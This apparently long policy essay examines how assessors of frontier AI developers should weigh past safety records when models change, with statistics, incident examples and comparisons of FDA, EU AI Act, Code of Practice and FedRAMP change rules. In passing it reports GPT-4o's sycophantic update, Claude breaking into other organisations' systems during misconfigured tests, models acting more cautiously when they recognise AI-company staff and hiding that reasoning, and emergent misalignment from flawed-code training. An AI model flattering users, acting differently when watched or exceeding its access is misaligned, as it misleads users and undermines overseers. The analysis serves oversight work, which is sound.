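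A separate laboratory, without access to the scores, would put every released model through the same tests. It could measure how many hours skilled attackers need to get past the safeguards, and how often the model takes actions that its user did not authorise. The analysts would have to compare models of similar ability, because a rich company may have both tidier records and more dangerous models. They should also compare releases from the same developer, because lasting differences between companies could not explain why one company's models did worse whenever it had rushed its own tests.

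The number of releases needed depends on how closely the scores and the test results move together. For a correlation r, the usual approximation is

n ≈ (2.8 / artanh r)² + 3

where n is the number of releases that gives an 80% chance of detecting the correlation at the conventional 5% level. A moderate correlation of 0.3 needs about 85 releases, and a weaker one of 0.2 needs about 194. If each of the ten developers makes a major release every 110 days, that means roughly two and a half years or almost six. In practice it would take longer, because releases from one company resemble each other and so provide less information than the same number from different companies.

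This study would show whether records predict safety, but not whether keeping them makes models safer. To test for an effect, developers could choose at random which releases get an extra internal audit before launch, and the laboratory could see whether those models did better. Developers may not want to randomize audits for their most capable models, but they could try it on smaller ones.

A larger study is possible among the many companies that build products on other developers' models. Researchers could take a few hundred applicants for ISO/IEC 42001 certification and a matched group of companies that had not applied. They would test all the products for resistance to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email to make a model misbehave. They would run the tests when the applicants first approached a certifier, when the certificates were issued and a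 year after that. The first test would help show whether applicants' products were already more resistant or became so as the companies prepared for certification, which the Danish study could not do. The study would reveal little about catastrophic risks from frontier models, but it could start soon if certifiers agreed to share their lists of applicants. Viswanathan and colleagues persuaded some of the world's largest certifiers to share data for their study of injuries.

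## How much earlier evidence survives a change of model

Even if a good record predicts safer products, a developer with a year of good records built them mostly with models it has since replaced. People who ask for twelve months of history assume that the older months are evidence about the current model. Many of those who would start the assessment immediately doubt this and would rather use the time to test the newest model. They disagree partly because they treat the record as a single thing, when a developer changes its models, safety framework and governance at very different speeds.

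### How often each part changes

Models change most often, sometimes without a new name. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) counts five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in the year after its launch in May 2024, or about one every ten weeks. Each involved new post-training, the later training that shapes a model's behavior, so a customer who used "GPT-4o" throughout that year used several different models.

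New models arrive at about the same pace. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists when METR added measurements of each model, and these dates are a rough guide to release dates.

| Developer | Models and dates added | Days between | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o3 (16 April 2025), GPT-5 (6 August), GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (19 November), GPT-5.2 (4 February 2026), GPT-5.3-Codex (20 February), GPT-5.4 (10 April) | 112, 105, 77, 16, 49 | 77 |
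| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (4 April 2025), Opus 4.1 (6 August), Sonnet 4.5 (30 September), Opus 4.5 (19 December), Opus 4.6 (20 February 2026), Mythos Preview (8 May) | 124, 55, 80, 63, 77 | 77 |

The individual gaps are unreliable because METR can be late in adding models. It added GPT-5.2 about two months after release, based on the dates in Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). METR also skips some models, so the true gaps are probably shorter on average. The median is below the 110 days that Gomez and colleagues cite for major releases, partly because the list includes models specialised for programming.

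If a developer replaces its model every 77 days, an assessor who arrives on a random day will, on average, find a model about 39 days old. That model will have been in use for a little over 40% of a three-month observation period and about 11% of a twelve-month one. Extending the period from three months to twelve adds nine months of evidence about earlier models and none about the current one. The older evidence keeps more of its value if the developer still sells the earlier models, as many do.

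Safety frameworks can change nearly as fast as models. Anthropic went from version 3.0 of its framework in February 2026 to version 3.3 by late May, and *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) cites a version that took effect in July. An observation period from March to May could have covered four versions of the rules, and a twelve-month period ending in July would have included the complete rewrite. OpenAI has promised to reassess its framework only once a year, although it may revise it more often. Frequent edits weaken the evidence less than new models do, because an assessor can compare the wording of the rule she is testing across versions. If the rule on release sign-offs did not change, for example, she can treat the whole period as one.

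Governance usually changes more slowly than models do. Brundage and colleagues include governance and safety culture among the things auditors can examine in depth at intervals, while they monitor a model's live behaviour continuously. But over the next few months, governance will change faster than usual at the companies that signed the White House accord, because they have agreed to set up new internal teams and board committees. An assessor who visits next summer and asks for twelve months of governance records may get six months of minutes from people who no longer oversee the work.

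### How much the models change

The number of releases would matter less if each new model were much like the last. METR's time horizon gives an idea of the difference. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that a model can complete half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Over t months they therefore grow by a factor of

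2^(t/3.6)

which is about 1.8 in three months and 10 in twelve. If the best model at the start of a twelve-month observation period could manage tasks that take a person two hours, the best model at the end could manage tasks of about twenty hours.

The estimate depends somewhat on the tasks. In January METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, compared with 109 days on an earlier set of tasks. At 89 days, growth over a year would be about seventeenfold. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although the horizons themselves were less certain. A 10% error in the 109-day figure would put twelve-month growth between about eightfold and thirteenfold.

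Internal figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also show a large change within a single year. The estimated success rate of OpenAI's coding agents on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. This rise is not directly comparable with METR's trend because a success rate cannot exceed 100%.

A longer time horizon weakens any argument that the next model will be safe because the last one could not do much harm, though it does not by itself make a model more dangerous. METR agreed that the risk from misalignment in Anthropic's July 2026 models was low mainly because it judged that those models could not do much harm. A year of incident-free two-hour tasks is also little evidence about what an agent will do in the fifteenth hour of a twenty-hour task, after it has met obstacles that the shorter tasks never contained.

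Anthropic's assessment of how much AI speeds up its research may have gone out of date within about three months. In August 2026 the company reported that its models had not reached a threshold in its framework, roughly the point at which AI makes overall progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the best guess in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was that progress had roughly doubled in speed within a year, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up in that estimate. In early November Anthropic wrote in a filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, thinks the company has already crossed it.

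It is hard to tell whether the August conclusion was right at first and later stopped being true, or was wrong from the start. METR has said that the July models may already have passed the early warning threshold for this kind of risk. Either way, anyone relying on the August report in November would have been using a conclusion that Anthropic no longer stated with the same confidence.

### Small changes with large effects

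A developer can also change a model's behaviour a great deal without making it more capable. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o over 24 and 25 April 2025, when about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

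By Sunday 27 April, the problem was clear to OpenAI's staff. Late that night they removed much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial when tested separately, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes the changes together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. The evidence from testing each change separately did not carry over to the combination.

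Before release, the automated evaluations looked fine and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, but its release process included no test for sycophancy. Managers weighed the testers' doubts against the favourable numbers and chose to launch, which OpenAI later called the wrong decision.

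An assessor checking whether staff had followed the release procedure would probably have found little wrong. The staff had run the evaluations, consulted the experts and made a reasoned decision. The procedure was at fault. It lacked a necessary test and gave too little weight to the people who noticed the problem, so a longer record of following it would not have helped.

The same episode is good evidence about a different control, emergency withdrawal. Staff noticed a serious fault within days, reduced the harm the same night and began withdrawing the update the next day. Few developers have such a public example, and it remains relevant after GPT-4o because it mostly concerns how the company monitors and replaces its models. An assessor might still ask whether 24 hours would be fast enough if the fault involved help with weapons.

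A fault may lie outside the model. When a configuration error let Claude break into other organisations' systems during security tests, the control that failed was the isolation of the test environment. Even a hundred properly isolated tests in which Claude behaved perfectly would not have shown whether the next environment was isolated, so someone had to check the connection each time.

### What a period without failures can support

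Statistics can show how much evidence an assessor loses when she counts only the current model. Suppose that serious incidents happen independently, at a constant rate of λ a month. The chance of seeing none in T months is e^(−λT). Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

λ = −ln(0.05) / T ≈ 3 / T

which is the 95% upper bound on the rate, the equivalent for time of the earlier bound for n occasions. Twelve months without an incident support a bound of 0.25 incidents a month, or three a year. Two months support a bound of 1.5 a month, or eighteen a year, which is six times weaker.

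Suppose the developer has had twelve clean months but introduced its current model two months ago. The assessor can use all twelve months if the old model was exactly as risky as the new one, but only the last two if the models have nothing in common. She could also give each of the ten older months a weight w between 0 and 1, and use 2 + 10w months as the effective length of the record.

| Weight on the ten older months | Effective record | Upper bound per month |
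|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 months | 1.5 |
| 0.2 | 4 months | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 7 months | 0.43 |
| 1 | 12 months | 0.25 |

People who disagree about the value of a long history are in effect giving different weights to the earlier model's record. An assessor cannot tell which weight is right from the absence of incidents, because the old and new models may have avoided them for different reasons. The assessor needs other evidence, such as how the developer trained the new model, whether the two models behave alike in the same tests, and whether customers use them for the same work.

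The bound also depends on what she counts. If a model handles 10 million conversations a day, it handles 600 million in two months. If none of them goes wrong in a particular way, the upper bound on the rate of that failure is one in 200 million conversations. Two months is therefore plenty for failures that occur within a single conversation, provided someone would notice them. It is much too short for events that could happen to the company only a few times a year, such as a theft of the model's weights.

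Someone also has to notice the failures. Anthropic found the January break-in only in August, so for seven months its records of that kind of failure looked better than they should have. A T of twelve months means twelve months in which the developer was properly looking for failures.

### The limits of operating evidence

Engineers who build software for aircraft and nuclear plants have worked on this problem for decades. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) examined how much reliability anyone could demonstrate in a complex program. They were responding to demands such as fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. By the formula above, a program would need to run for 3 billion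 hours, or about 342,000 years, without a failure for operating experience alone to support that claim.

Nobody asks an AI developer for that figure, but the same difficulty arises with much less demanding targets. To show at 95% confidence that a model would cause a catastrophe less than once a century, a developer would need to operate it for 300 years without one, which is impossible if the model lasts 77 days. A clean operating record can rule out frequent failures, but an argument about rare disasters needs other evidence.

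Finding and fixing faults helps less and less as a program improves. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from testing a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They attribute this to the faults that show up most often being removed first, which leaves the rarer ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

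A repair can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini wrote that the possible increase in unreliability from a bad repair is "unbounded". They thought the only way to become confident in a repair was to run the program for a long time without the repair causing a failure. They were thinking of engineers who change some lines of code. Retraining a model may change billions of numbers at once, and nobody can read through the result to see what else has changed. On their reasoning, an assessor should at first give little weight to evidence from the months before the change, and give it more only for a good reason.

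They also point out that a program's reliability depends on where people use it. An operating system may run well at one site and badly at another. The title of a 2026 paper, *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, makes the same claim about AI. A developer that sells an unchanged chatbot to hospitals for the first time therefore has less relevant operating history than the total in its logs.

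### Replacing a system with one thought to be better

Developers usually believe that a new model is safer than the one it replaces, often with good reason. If the old model was acceptable and the new one is at least as good, it may seem cautious for the assessor to treat the old model's record as a minimum, starting from what she believed about the old model and adding the new evidence.

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) studied this situation in *On reliability assessment when a software-based system is replaced*. They assume that the two systems are similar, the old one has a known history, and the assessor has some confidence that the new one is an improvement. Their Bayesian method starts from a degree of belief and updates it as evidence arrives. It requires very little prior knowledge from the assessor and guarantees a conservative answer, so it should not overstate the new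 system's reliability.

Ordinary updating can go wrong here. Suppose an assessor is 80% sure that the old model was good and would cause one incident every hundred months, and sees a 20% chance that it had a fault that would cause two incidents a month. The developer then makes a new model that is certainly no worse. If the old model was good, the new one is just as good. If the old model had the fault, the new one still has it but causes only one incident every four months.

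The new model then runs for two months without an incident. If the assessor simply transfers her beliefs about the old model, she calculates that a model with the fault would almost certainly have caused an incident by now:

(0.2 × e^(−4)) / (0.2 × e^(−4) + 0.8 × e^(−0.02)) ≈ 0.5%

But the fault has become rarer, so two quiet months are weaker evidence that it is absent:

(0.2 × e^(−0.5)) / (0.2 × e^(−0.5) + 0.8 × e^(−0.02)) ≈ 13%

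The expected number of incidents is also about twice what she would calculate from her beliefs about the old model. She was right that the new model was at least as good as the old one, but her calculation was too optimistic because the improvement made the remaining fault harder to detect.

AI developers could easily produce a new model that keeps an old fault in a weaker form. Suppose a known trick gets past a model's safeguards on most attempts, and the developer trains the next model to resist it. If the trick still works on one attempt in fifty, the new model is safer, but a test of a few dozen attempts may well miss the fault. The assessor should ask the developer what it changed and then search hardest for weaker versions of the old faults.

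The problem is common in other industries. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) connects it to terms such as "proven in use", which people rely on when they ask a regulator to accept a critical system. An AI developer makes much the same claim when it points to its previous model's clean record.

### A certificate for last year's version

Some certification schemes, such as the Common Criteria, avoid the question by covering only a single version. The Common Criteria is an international standard for the security of products such as firewalls and operating systems. An accredited laboratory examines one version of a product in one configuration, and more than thirty countries recognise the certificate. Patel (2026), who used to carry out these evaluations, describes in *SoK* what happens when the product changes.

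When the manufacturer of a certified firewall issues a security patch, customers must choose between installing it, which takes them off the certified version, and keeping a certified version with a known weakness. The scheme can extend certificates to minor updates, but this takes longer than issuing the patches. If ChatGPT had held such a certificate in April 2025, the Sunday-night change to the system prompt would have made it safer but also taken it outside its certified configuration.

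An evaluation takes months or years. If a company ships new software every day or week, the laboratory may finish evaluating a version that nobody uses any more. A change of build during the evaluation can also make weeks of evidence useless. A developer that releases a new model every 77 days would replace the model at least twice during a six-month evaluation.

Patel draws on one evaluator's experience and public records, and makes no claim about how often each problem occurs. But the problem follows from the scheme's design. A certificate that names an exact version accurately states what the laboratory examined, but it quickly loses value when the product keeps changing. Patel considers certifying the process that produces new versions, or only a stable core, and thinks neither approach is ready yet.

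### Whether evidence about procedures lasts longer

People who value a long record can accept that last year's incident counts are poor evidence about this year's model and still reasonably want to know whether the company follows its own rules. The same board and managers, and often the same release software, deal with one model after another. Each new model is another chance to check the release procedure, so frequent releases make that record longer.

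Evidence about many ordinary controls remains useful after a change of model. Removing a former employee's access on time and blocking unsigned releases in software do not depend on which model the company sells. An assessor who arrives a week after a launch can therefore give almost full weight to a year of this evidence.

Earlier evidence is weaker for the controls that deal most directly with dangerous models, because their success depends on the model. A safety test that works on one generation may fail on the next. In August 2026 Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, reported that frontier models behave somewhat differently depending on whom they believe they are talking to. The effects were small on average, but the models' answers tended to be more cautious with employees of AI companies. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the person, but Transluce's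 head, Jacob Steinhardt, told Krywko (2026) in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that this is no longer visible in newer models. Even if a company had a perfect record of reading its models' reasoning before each release, that control would now catch less than it used to.

Some of the most important rules have also rarely applied. A framework's most demanding duties begin when a model crosses a threshold, so a record from before that point shows how staff behaved when the rules were relatively easy to follow. If Anthropic crosses its threshold on AI research, it plans to have taken specific steps by then to make its models harder to steal and to monitor its own AI development. Years of punctual risk reports are some evidence that it will do so, since a company that neglects small duties will probably neglect large ones. They are weaker evidence that it would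 accept a long delay while a competitor caught up.

A developer can also shorten its useful record by improving its procedures after a failure. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when quantitative results are good. These changes are sensible, but they mean that records from before May 2025 describe a weaker procedure. An assessor who required a long record under unchanged rules would give OpenAI less credit because it had improved its rules.

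The table gives a rough idea of how much weight an assessor could put on last year's evidence after a new model arrives.

| Evidence from last year | Weight now | What would lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Removal of former employees' access | Nearly full | New staff or a new access system |
| Software block on unsigned releases | Nearly full | A change to the deployment software |
| Release decisions by the same managers | Substantial | Higher stakes than in any earlier decision |
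| Ability of safety tests to find a known problem | Moderate until rechecked | A model that recognises tests or hides its reasoning |
| Incident rate in public use | Low to moderate | New abilities, new kinds of customer |
| Results of dangerous-capability tests | Very low | Already specific to the old version |

The weights are judgements, and they assume that people carry out the procedures, which is becoming less true. OpenAI reported that its agents, working on their own, had a success rate of 79% at monitoring training runs and 25% at writing the code that runs its models for users. If a developer also has agents read safety alerts or check that tests finished before a launch, the quality of those controls will depend on the model doing the work. Replacing that model is then like replacing the whole team at once, so the assessor should count evidence for those controls only from the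 date of the change.

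## Rules agreed in advance for when a change needs a new assessment

Some regulators set out in advance which changes an existing assessment covers, how the company must test those changes, and which changes need a new assessment. Without such rules, an assessor must decide after every update how much of the old evidence still counts, often under pressure. The developer has a launch date and wants earlier results to carry over, while the assessor can protect herself from blame by asking for all the evidence again.

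Rules agreed in advance could suit a company with little operating history. A start-up that has never updated a model can still write down how it expects to change one and how it will check the result, and an assessor can judge that plan on the first visit. Each later update then shows whether staff followed the plan.

### Medical devices with approved plans for change

With a predetermined change control plan, the FDA approves future changes to a single device, rather than approving the company as it tried to do in its precertification pilot. The manufacturer submits the plan with its application to sell the device, and the agency reviews the two together. Once the FDA approves them, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application for each one, as the law firm Ropes & Gray (2024) explains.

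The agency issued the latest version of its guidance on 18 August 2025, according to the National Law Review. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) asks for three parts:

- a description of the planned modifications
- the methods for developing, validating and implementing them
- an assessment of their impact

Suppose a manufacturer sells software that looks for irregular heartbeats in recordings from one make of monitor. The first part of its plan might describe retraining the software on recordings from two other makes. The second would set out the data, the test and the pass mark, say detecting 95% of known cases on every make. The third would cover what could go wrong, such as the software getting better on the new monitors but worse on the old one.

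Manufacturers can include a change control plan in an application by any of the three main routes to the American market, including the one for the highest-risk devices. The FDA generally expects the planned changes to leave the device's intended use the same. An early example is Caption Guidance, software that shows medical staff how to move the probe when taking ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020, and noted in its 2021 action plan for AI software that the manufacturer had used a change control plan for future modifications. A manufacturer can describe and test improvements to this kind of guidance in advance. The company would presumably need a new application if it wanted the software to diagnose heart disease from the images.

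Frontier developers would find the first part of such a plan hard to write, because they often don't know what a training run will add to a model's abilities. The second part would be easier to adopt, because a developer can commit to tests and pass marks before it trains a model, when nobody yet knows which results would be inconvenient.

### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act applies its strictest product rules to "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or acts as a safety component in a regulated product. The provider, usually the company that sells the system, must complete a conformity assessment before the sale. In the fullest procedure, set out in the European Commission's *Article 43*, an outside organisation called a notified body examines the provider's quality management system and the product's technical documentation.

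Most providers will not face that procedure, because those whose systems are used for hiring, education and most of the other listed purposes assess themselves. Providers of biometric systems can also assess themselves if they fully apply the EU's harmonised standards. AI in regulated products follows the procedure in the law for that product, which may involve an outside assessor.

In July 2026 the EU postponed the rules. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, which gives a company with an old hiring tool a reason not to improve it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

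Once a system has passed its assessment, the provider needs a new one only after a "substantial modification". Schnurr (2026) explains in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* that a change qualifies if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn after sale, Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation.

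Whether a change needs a new assessment depends largely on what the provider "foresaw". Schnurr points out that providers can choose how broad to make the first assessment, and that a broad one reduces the need for later ones. A broad assessment is reasonable if the provider has tested the whole range of changes it describes. But a sentence such as "we may retrain the model to improve performance" would cover almost any change, and a notified body should reject it.

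Even after a substantial modification, the Commission's general guide to product rules lets a manufacturer keep earlier test results and documents for anything the change does not affect.

Schnurr tests the definition on a retailer that buys software to rank outside applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer starts using it to choose employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds analysis of video recordings, it has probably made a substantial modification. Other changes are harder to classify. The retailer might retrain the model on the last twelve months of applications and find that accuracy has shifted slightly between demographic groups. It might lower the score needed for the shortlist without changing the code. Or the vendor might replace the underlying language model with a newer one. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on which changes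 count as substantial modifications.

An approved plan can also miss effects on other companies' products. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses software that estimates the risk of surgery, and a second vendor's alarm system uses the estimate to decide how closely to watch each patient afterwards. The first vendor retrains its software under a plan it declared in advance, making it more accurate for elderly patients. The estimates now mean something slightly different, so the alarms may get worse even though nobody changed them. AI developers whose models run inside thousands of other products could easily cause the same problem.

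### Updated models under the EU Code of Practice

Under the high-risk rules, a changed system is compared with the purpose in its first assessment. A general-purpose model has no such purpose, so the EU handles these models separately. A developer can use the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) to show that it meets its duties. The code's safety chapter covers the models that could cause harm on the largest scale.

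Before release, the developer must identify the severe risks from the model, analyse them, decide whether they are acceptable, and add safeguards if they are not. It explains the decision in a report to the EU's AI Office. It must also choose "trigger points" for lighter tests throughout the model's life and justify them in its safety framework. The trigger points could depend on elapsed time, the computing power used in training, the stage of development or who has access to the model. If a lighter test gives a worrying result, the developer must widen the assessment or repeat it in full.

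The developer has to revise its report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. Further training, new tools, a serious incident or better testing methods could provide such grounds. If the developer undermines that case by deliberately changing the model, it must finish a full assessment and the revised report before it releases the change. It must also update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months, with a few exceptions, such as when the model has not changed. In a full reassessment, the developer can reuse any parts of the previous assessment that are "still appropriate".

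The Code normally requires independent outside evaluation, but it exempts a model that is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The developer must show that the two models perform comparably on benchmarks and are built in a similar way. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* states that developers also don't have to publish summaries of their reports on such models.

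This exemption makes sense for a smaller, cheaper version of an assessed model. It is riskier for an update, because two models with the same benchmark scores can behave differently in ways the benchmarks do not measure, as users of GPT-4o discovered in April 2025. The developer also makes the comparison itself, and it has an incentive to find the models similar because then no outsider has to test the new one. An assessor could reasonably ask to run a few tests on both models before accepting the developer's claim.

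### Cloud services used by American agencies

Security assessors have dealt with frequent updates for longer. FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services for federal agencies, used to make providers ask permission before a significant change. FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) calls this rule one of the largest historical incentives for building separate government versions of cloud services. The rule was meant to protect agencies, but it also discouraged providers from giving them the same improvements as other customers.

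FedRAMP's replacement, *Significant Change Notification* (2026), requires only a notice for most changes. New applicants on the programme's newer route, 20x, have had to follow these rules since 4 July 2026. The rules become compulsory for other providers on 1 January 2027, with grace periods for existing ones.

| Type of change | Example | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | Ordinary security patches | No notice |
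| Adaptive | Adding a model to an approved AI service without exposing agency data to new services | Give notice within 10 business days after finishing |
| Transformative | A new AI feature that trains on agency data | Give notice 30 and 10 business days before starting, then again after finishing and after checking the result |
| Change of certification class | Moving the service to a different FedRAMP class | Get a new assessment |

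The provider decides which type a change is, and could be tempted to call a transformative change adaptive. To discourage this, FedRAMP makes providers keep a record of how they evaluated each change and hand it over on request. FedRAMP recommends outside review before a transformative change only where a security decision needs human judgement, and does not require it.

If FedRAMP puts a provider on a formal corrective action plan, it may require the provider to delay significant changes or seek approval for them in advance. A new AI developer could likewise have to seek approval in advance until it has classified about a dozen changes correctly.

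FedRAMP also lets providers make any significant change immediately in an emergency, as long as they supply the notices and complete the appropriate assessment afterwards. AI developers need a similar exception so that they don't have to wait 30 business days to withdraw a dangerous update.

### One update under all four sets of rules

A hypothetical developer sells its model directly and also uses it in three products: an FDA-authorised device that suggests diagnoses to doctors, a European hiring tool, and a chatbot for American agencies. In one release, it retrains the model on recent medical papers, adds a web search tool run by another company, and loosens a filter that had been refusing legitimate questions about infectious diseases. The FDA plan and the first EU assessment both mention retraining but not the other two changes.

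| Rules | Retraining | Search tool | Looser filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA plan, for the device | Covered if it passes the agreed tests | Outside the plan; probably a new application | Outside the plan; probably a new application |
| EU high-risk rules, for the hiring tool | Covered if the results stay within the planned limits | Probably a new assessment | Probably no new assessment |
| EU Code, for the model itself | Full assessment if abilities change materially | Full assessment if it materially increases what the model can do | Full assessment likely |
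| FedRAMP, for the chatbot | Notice afterwards | Notice beforehand if agency data goes to the search company | Possibly no notice |

The search tool raises the most problems under the product rules. It would let the model in the hiring tool look up applicants online, which nobody tested in the first assessment. Schnurr cites access to external tools as an example of a change that could affect compliance. But hiring is one of the uses for which providers assess themselves, so the developer would carry out the new assessment without an outside assessor.

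The looser filter is probably the most dangerous of the three changes, since it could help someone who wants to spread a disease. The hiring rules and FedRAMP might both ignore it. The filter has little to do with ranking job applicants. FedRAMP's 2025 draft definitions describe a significant change as one likely to "substantively affect the security or privacy posture" of a system, and a chatbot can give dangerous advice without leaking any data. Both omissions would be reasonable, because the two schemes protect against different harms. An assessor of frontier models therefore has to start from the harms she is worried about and ask which changes could make them more likely, rather than borrow another industry's list of important changes.

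The table is also misleading because it treats the changes separately. A model that is trained on the latest papers, can search for missing information and refuses fewer questions may be much more dangerous than a model with only one of those changes. OpenAI's bad GPT-4o update likewise combined changes that had each looked beneficial. The developer should test the final version with all three changes in place, and the rules should apply to the release as a whole. Of the four schemes, the Code comes closest to this because its test is whether the case for the whole model still holds.

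### How large a change is material

A fair objection to these schemes is that they shift the argument to the meaning of a word. The word is "substantial" in the AI Act, "material" in the Code and "significant" in FedRAMP, and Illinois will require new reports on "substantially" changed models. No regulator has said how many more points on a test of biological knowledge, or how much extra autonomy, would require a new assessment. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a paper on vehicles and other machines that use large AI models, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues list certification over a system's lifetime as an open research problem.

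Schnurr proposes that the Commission publish general criteria, lists of changes that do and do not count, and a guide to where changes occur, whether in the model, the surrounding system, the safeguards or the organisation. He wants routine updates to stay outside the rules. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the companies that supported the project behind his paper, and they would benefit from a narrow definition of the changes that count. Schnurr alone is responsible for the paper's conclusions.

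Lists like these help with obvious cases but could be dangerous if they exempt whole types of update, because the size or subject of an edit can be a poor guide to its effect. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. A model trained on examples in which users asked for the flawed code for a security class did not develop this problem, though both updates would have appeared on a list as "further training on programming data".

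A better rule would define a material change by its effect on test results. The developer would run the same tests on every release, however small the edit, and the assessor would return if any result crossed an agreed limit. Setting the limit takes some judgement, but the developer and assessor can at least do it before they see the results.

The tests have to be large enough to detect the change. Suppose a safeguard lets through a fraction p₁ of dangerous requests before an update and p₂ afterwards. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the conventional 5% level, the developer needs to try roughly

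n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

requests on each version. To detect a rise from 1% to 2%, it needs about 2,300. For a rise from 1% to 1.5%, it needs about 7,700. Automated tests can reach those numbers, but a team of human experts working for a week cannot. A developer that tried 200 requests and found no significant difference would have learned very little about whether the safeguard had become twice as leaky.

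Small changes can also add up. If the agreed limit lets the share of dangerous requests that get through rise by half a percentage point with each release, five releases could raise it from 1% to 3.5% without triggering a new assessment. Schnurr suggests checking periodically whether a series of minor updates has become a substantial modification. A simpler remedy is to compare each release with the last version the assessor examined, so that the half-point limit applies to the total change since then.

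No limit will catch a problem that nobody thought to test for, so the rules also need an expiry date and a way for staff or outside researchers to call the assessor back when they notice something odd. Brundage and colleagues would go further and have auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, so that it lapses automatically when one of them fails. A finding might hold only while the filter blocks 99% of a standard set of attacks. If a hobbyist published a trick that got past the filter half the time, the finding would lapse even though the developer had changed nothing. Change control plans handle such cases less well because they mostly cover changes the company makes itself.

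Combining these ideas, an assessor and a frontier developer could agree on something like this before the first assessment ends:

| Event | What happens to the earlier assessment |
|---|---|
| Any release, with all results within the limits | It stands, for at most six months from the assessor's last examination |
| A result crosses a limit | The assessor re-examines the affected conclusions before release |
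| A new tool that acts outside the company's systems, or a weaker safeguard against a severe harm | The same, whatever the test results |
| An urgent fix that strengthens a safeguard | Release at once; the developer runs the full tests within 10 business days |
| A kind of change the agreement does not mention | The assessor decides before release whether it matters |

The imaginary developer would have to call the assessor back for both the search tool and the filter. She would test the combined release for biological and cyber risks but would not need to repeat her work on how the company removes former employees' access. If the developer had only retrained the model, and every result had stayed within the limits, it could have released the update without waiting for her.

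Some of these limits will be wrong, and at first they should probably trigger too many new assessments rather than too few. The lack of an agreed definition of "material" is still a weak reason to have no limits, because somebody has to decide whether each update is material. Without rules, the developer will usually make that decision a few days before launch, when it already knows the test results.

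## Continuous assessment in place of a qualifying period

Agreed limits only help if somebody notices when a result crosses one. In most of the schemes described so far, that person works for the developer, and the outside assessor learns of a problem when the company reports it or at her next visit. Supporters of continuous assessment want her to gather evidence throughout the developer's work, starting with its first model. Nobody then has to decide whether to require three months of history or twelve before she begins, because she can draw modest conclusions at first and firmer ones as the record grows.

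Brundage and colleagues describe the fullest version of this idea. They would base the frequency of each check on how fast its subject can change. Governance, safety culture, security and incident response change slowly, so auditors would examine them in depth once or twice a year. A training run, a release or a serious incident would trigger its own review of whether the controls worked and the company's decision was sound. Software would continuously monitor live behaviour and settings, and raise an alert when they departed from what the auditors had approved.

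Settings need constant monitoring because engineers can make a product more dangerous without changing its model, for example by loosening a filter. But software that monitors the main product would miss a version with fewer safeguards that the company built for one customer or that only its researchers use. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to assess the whole company and to state which systems a favourable finding does not cover.

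### Four levels of assurance

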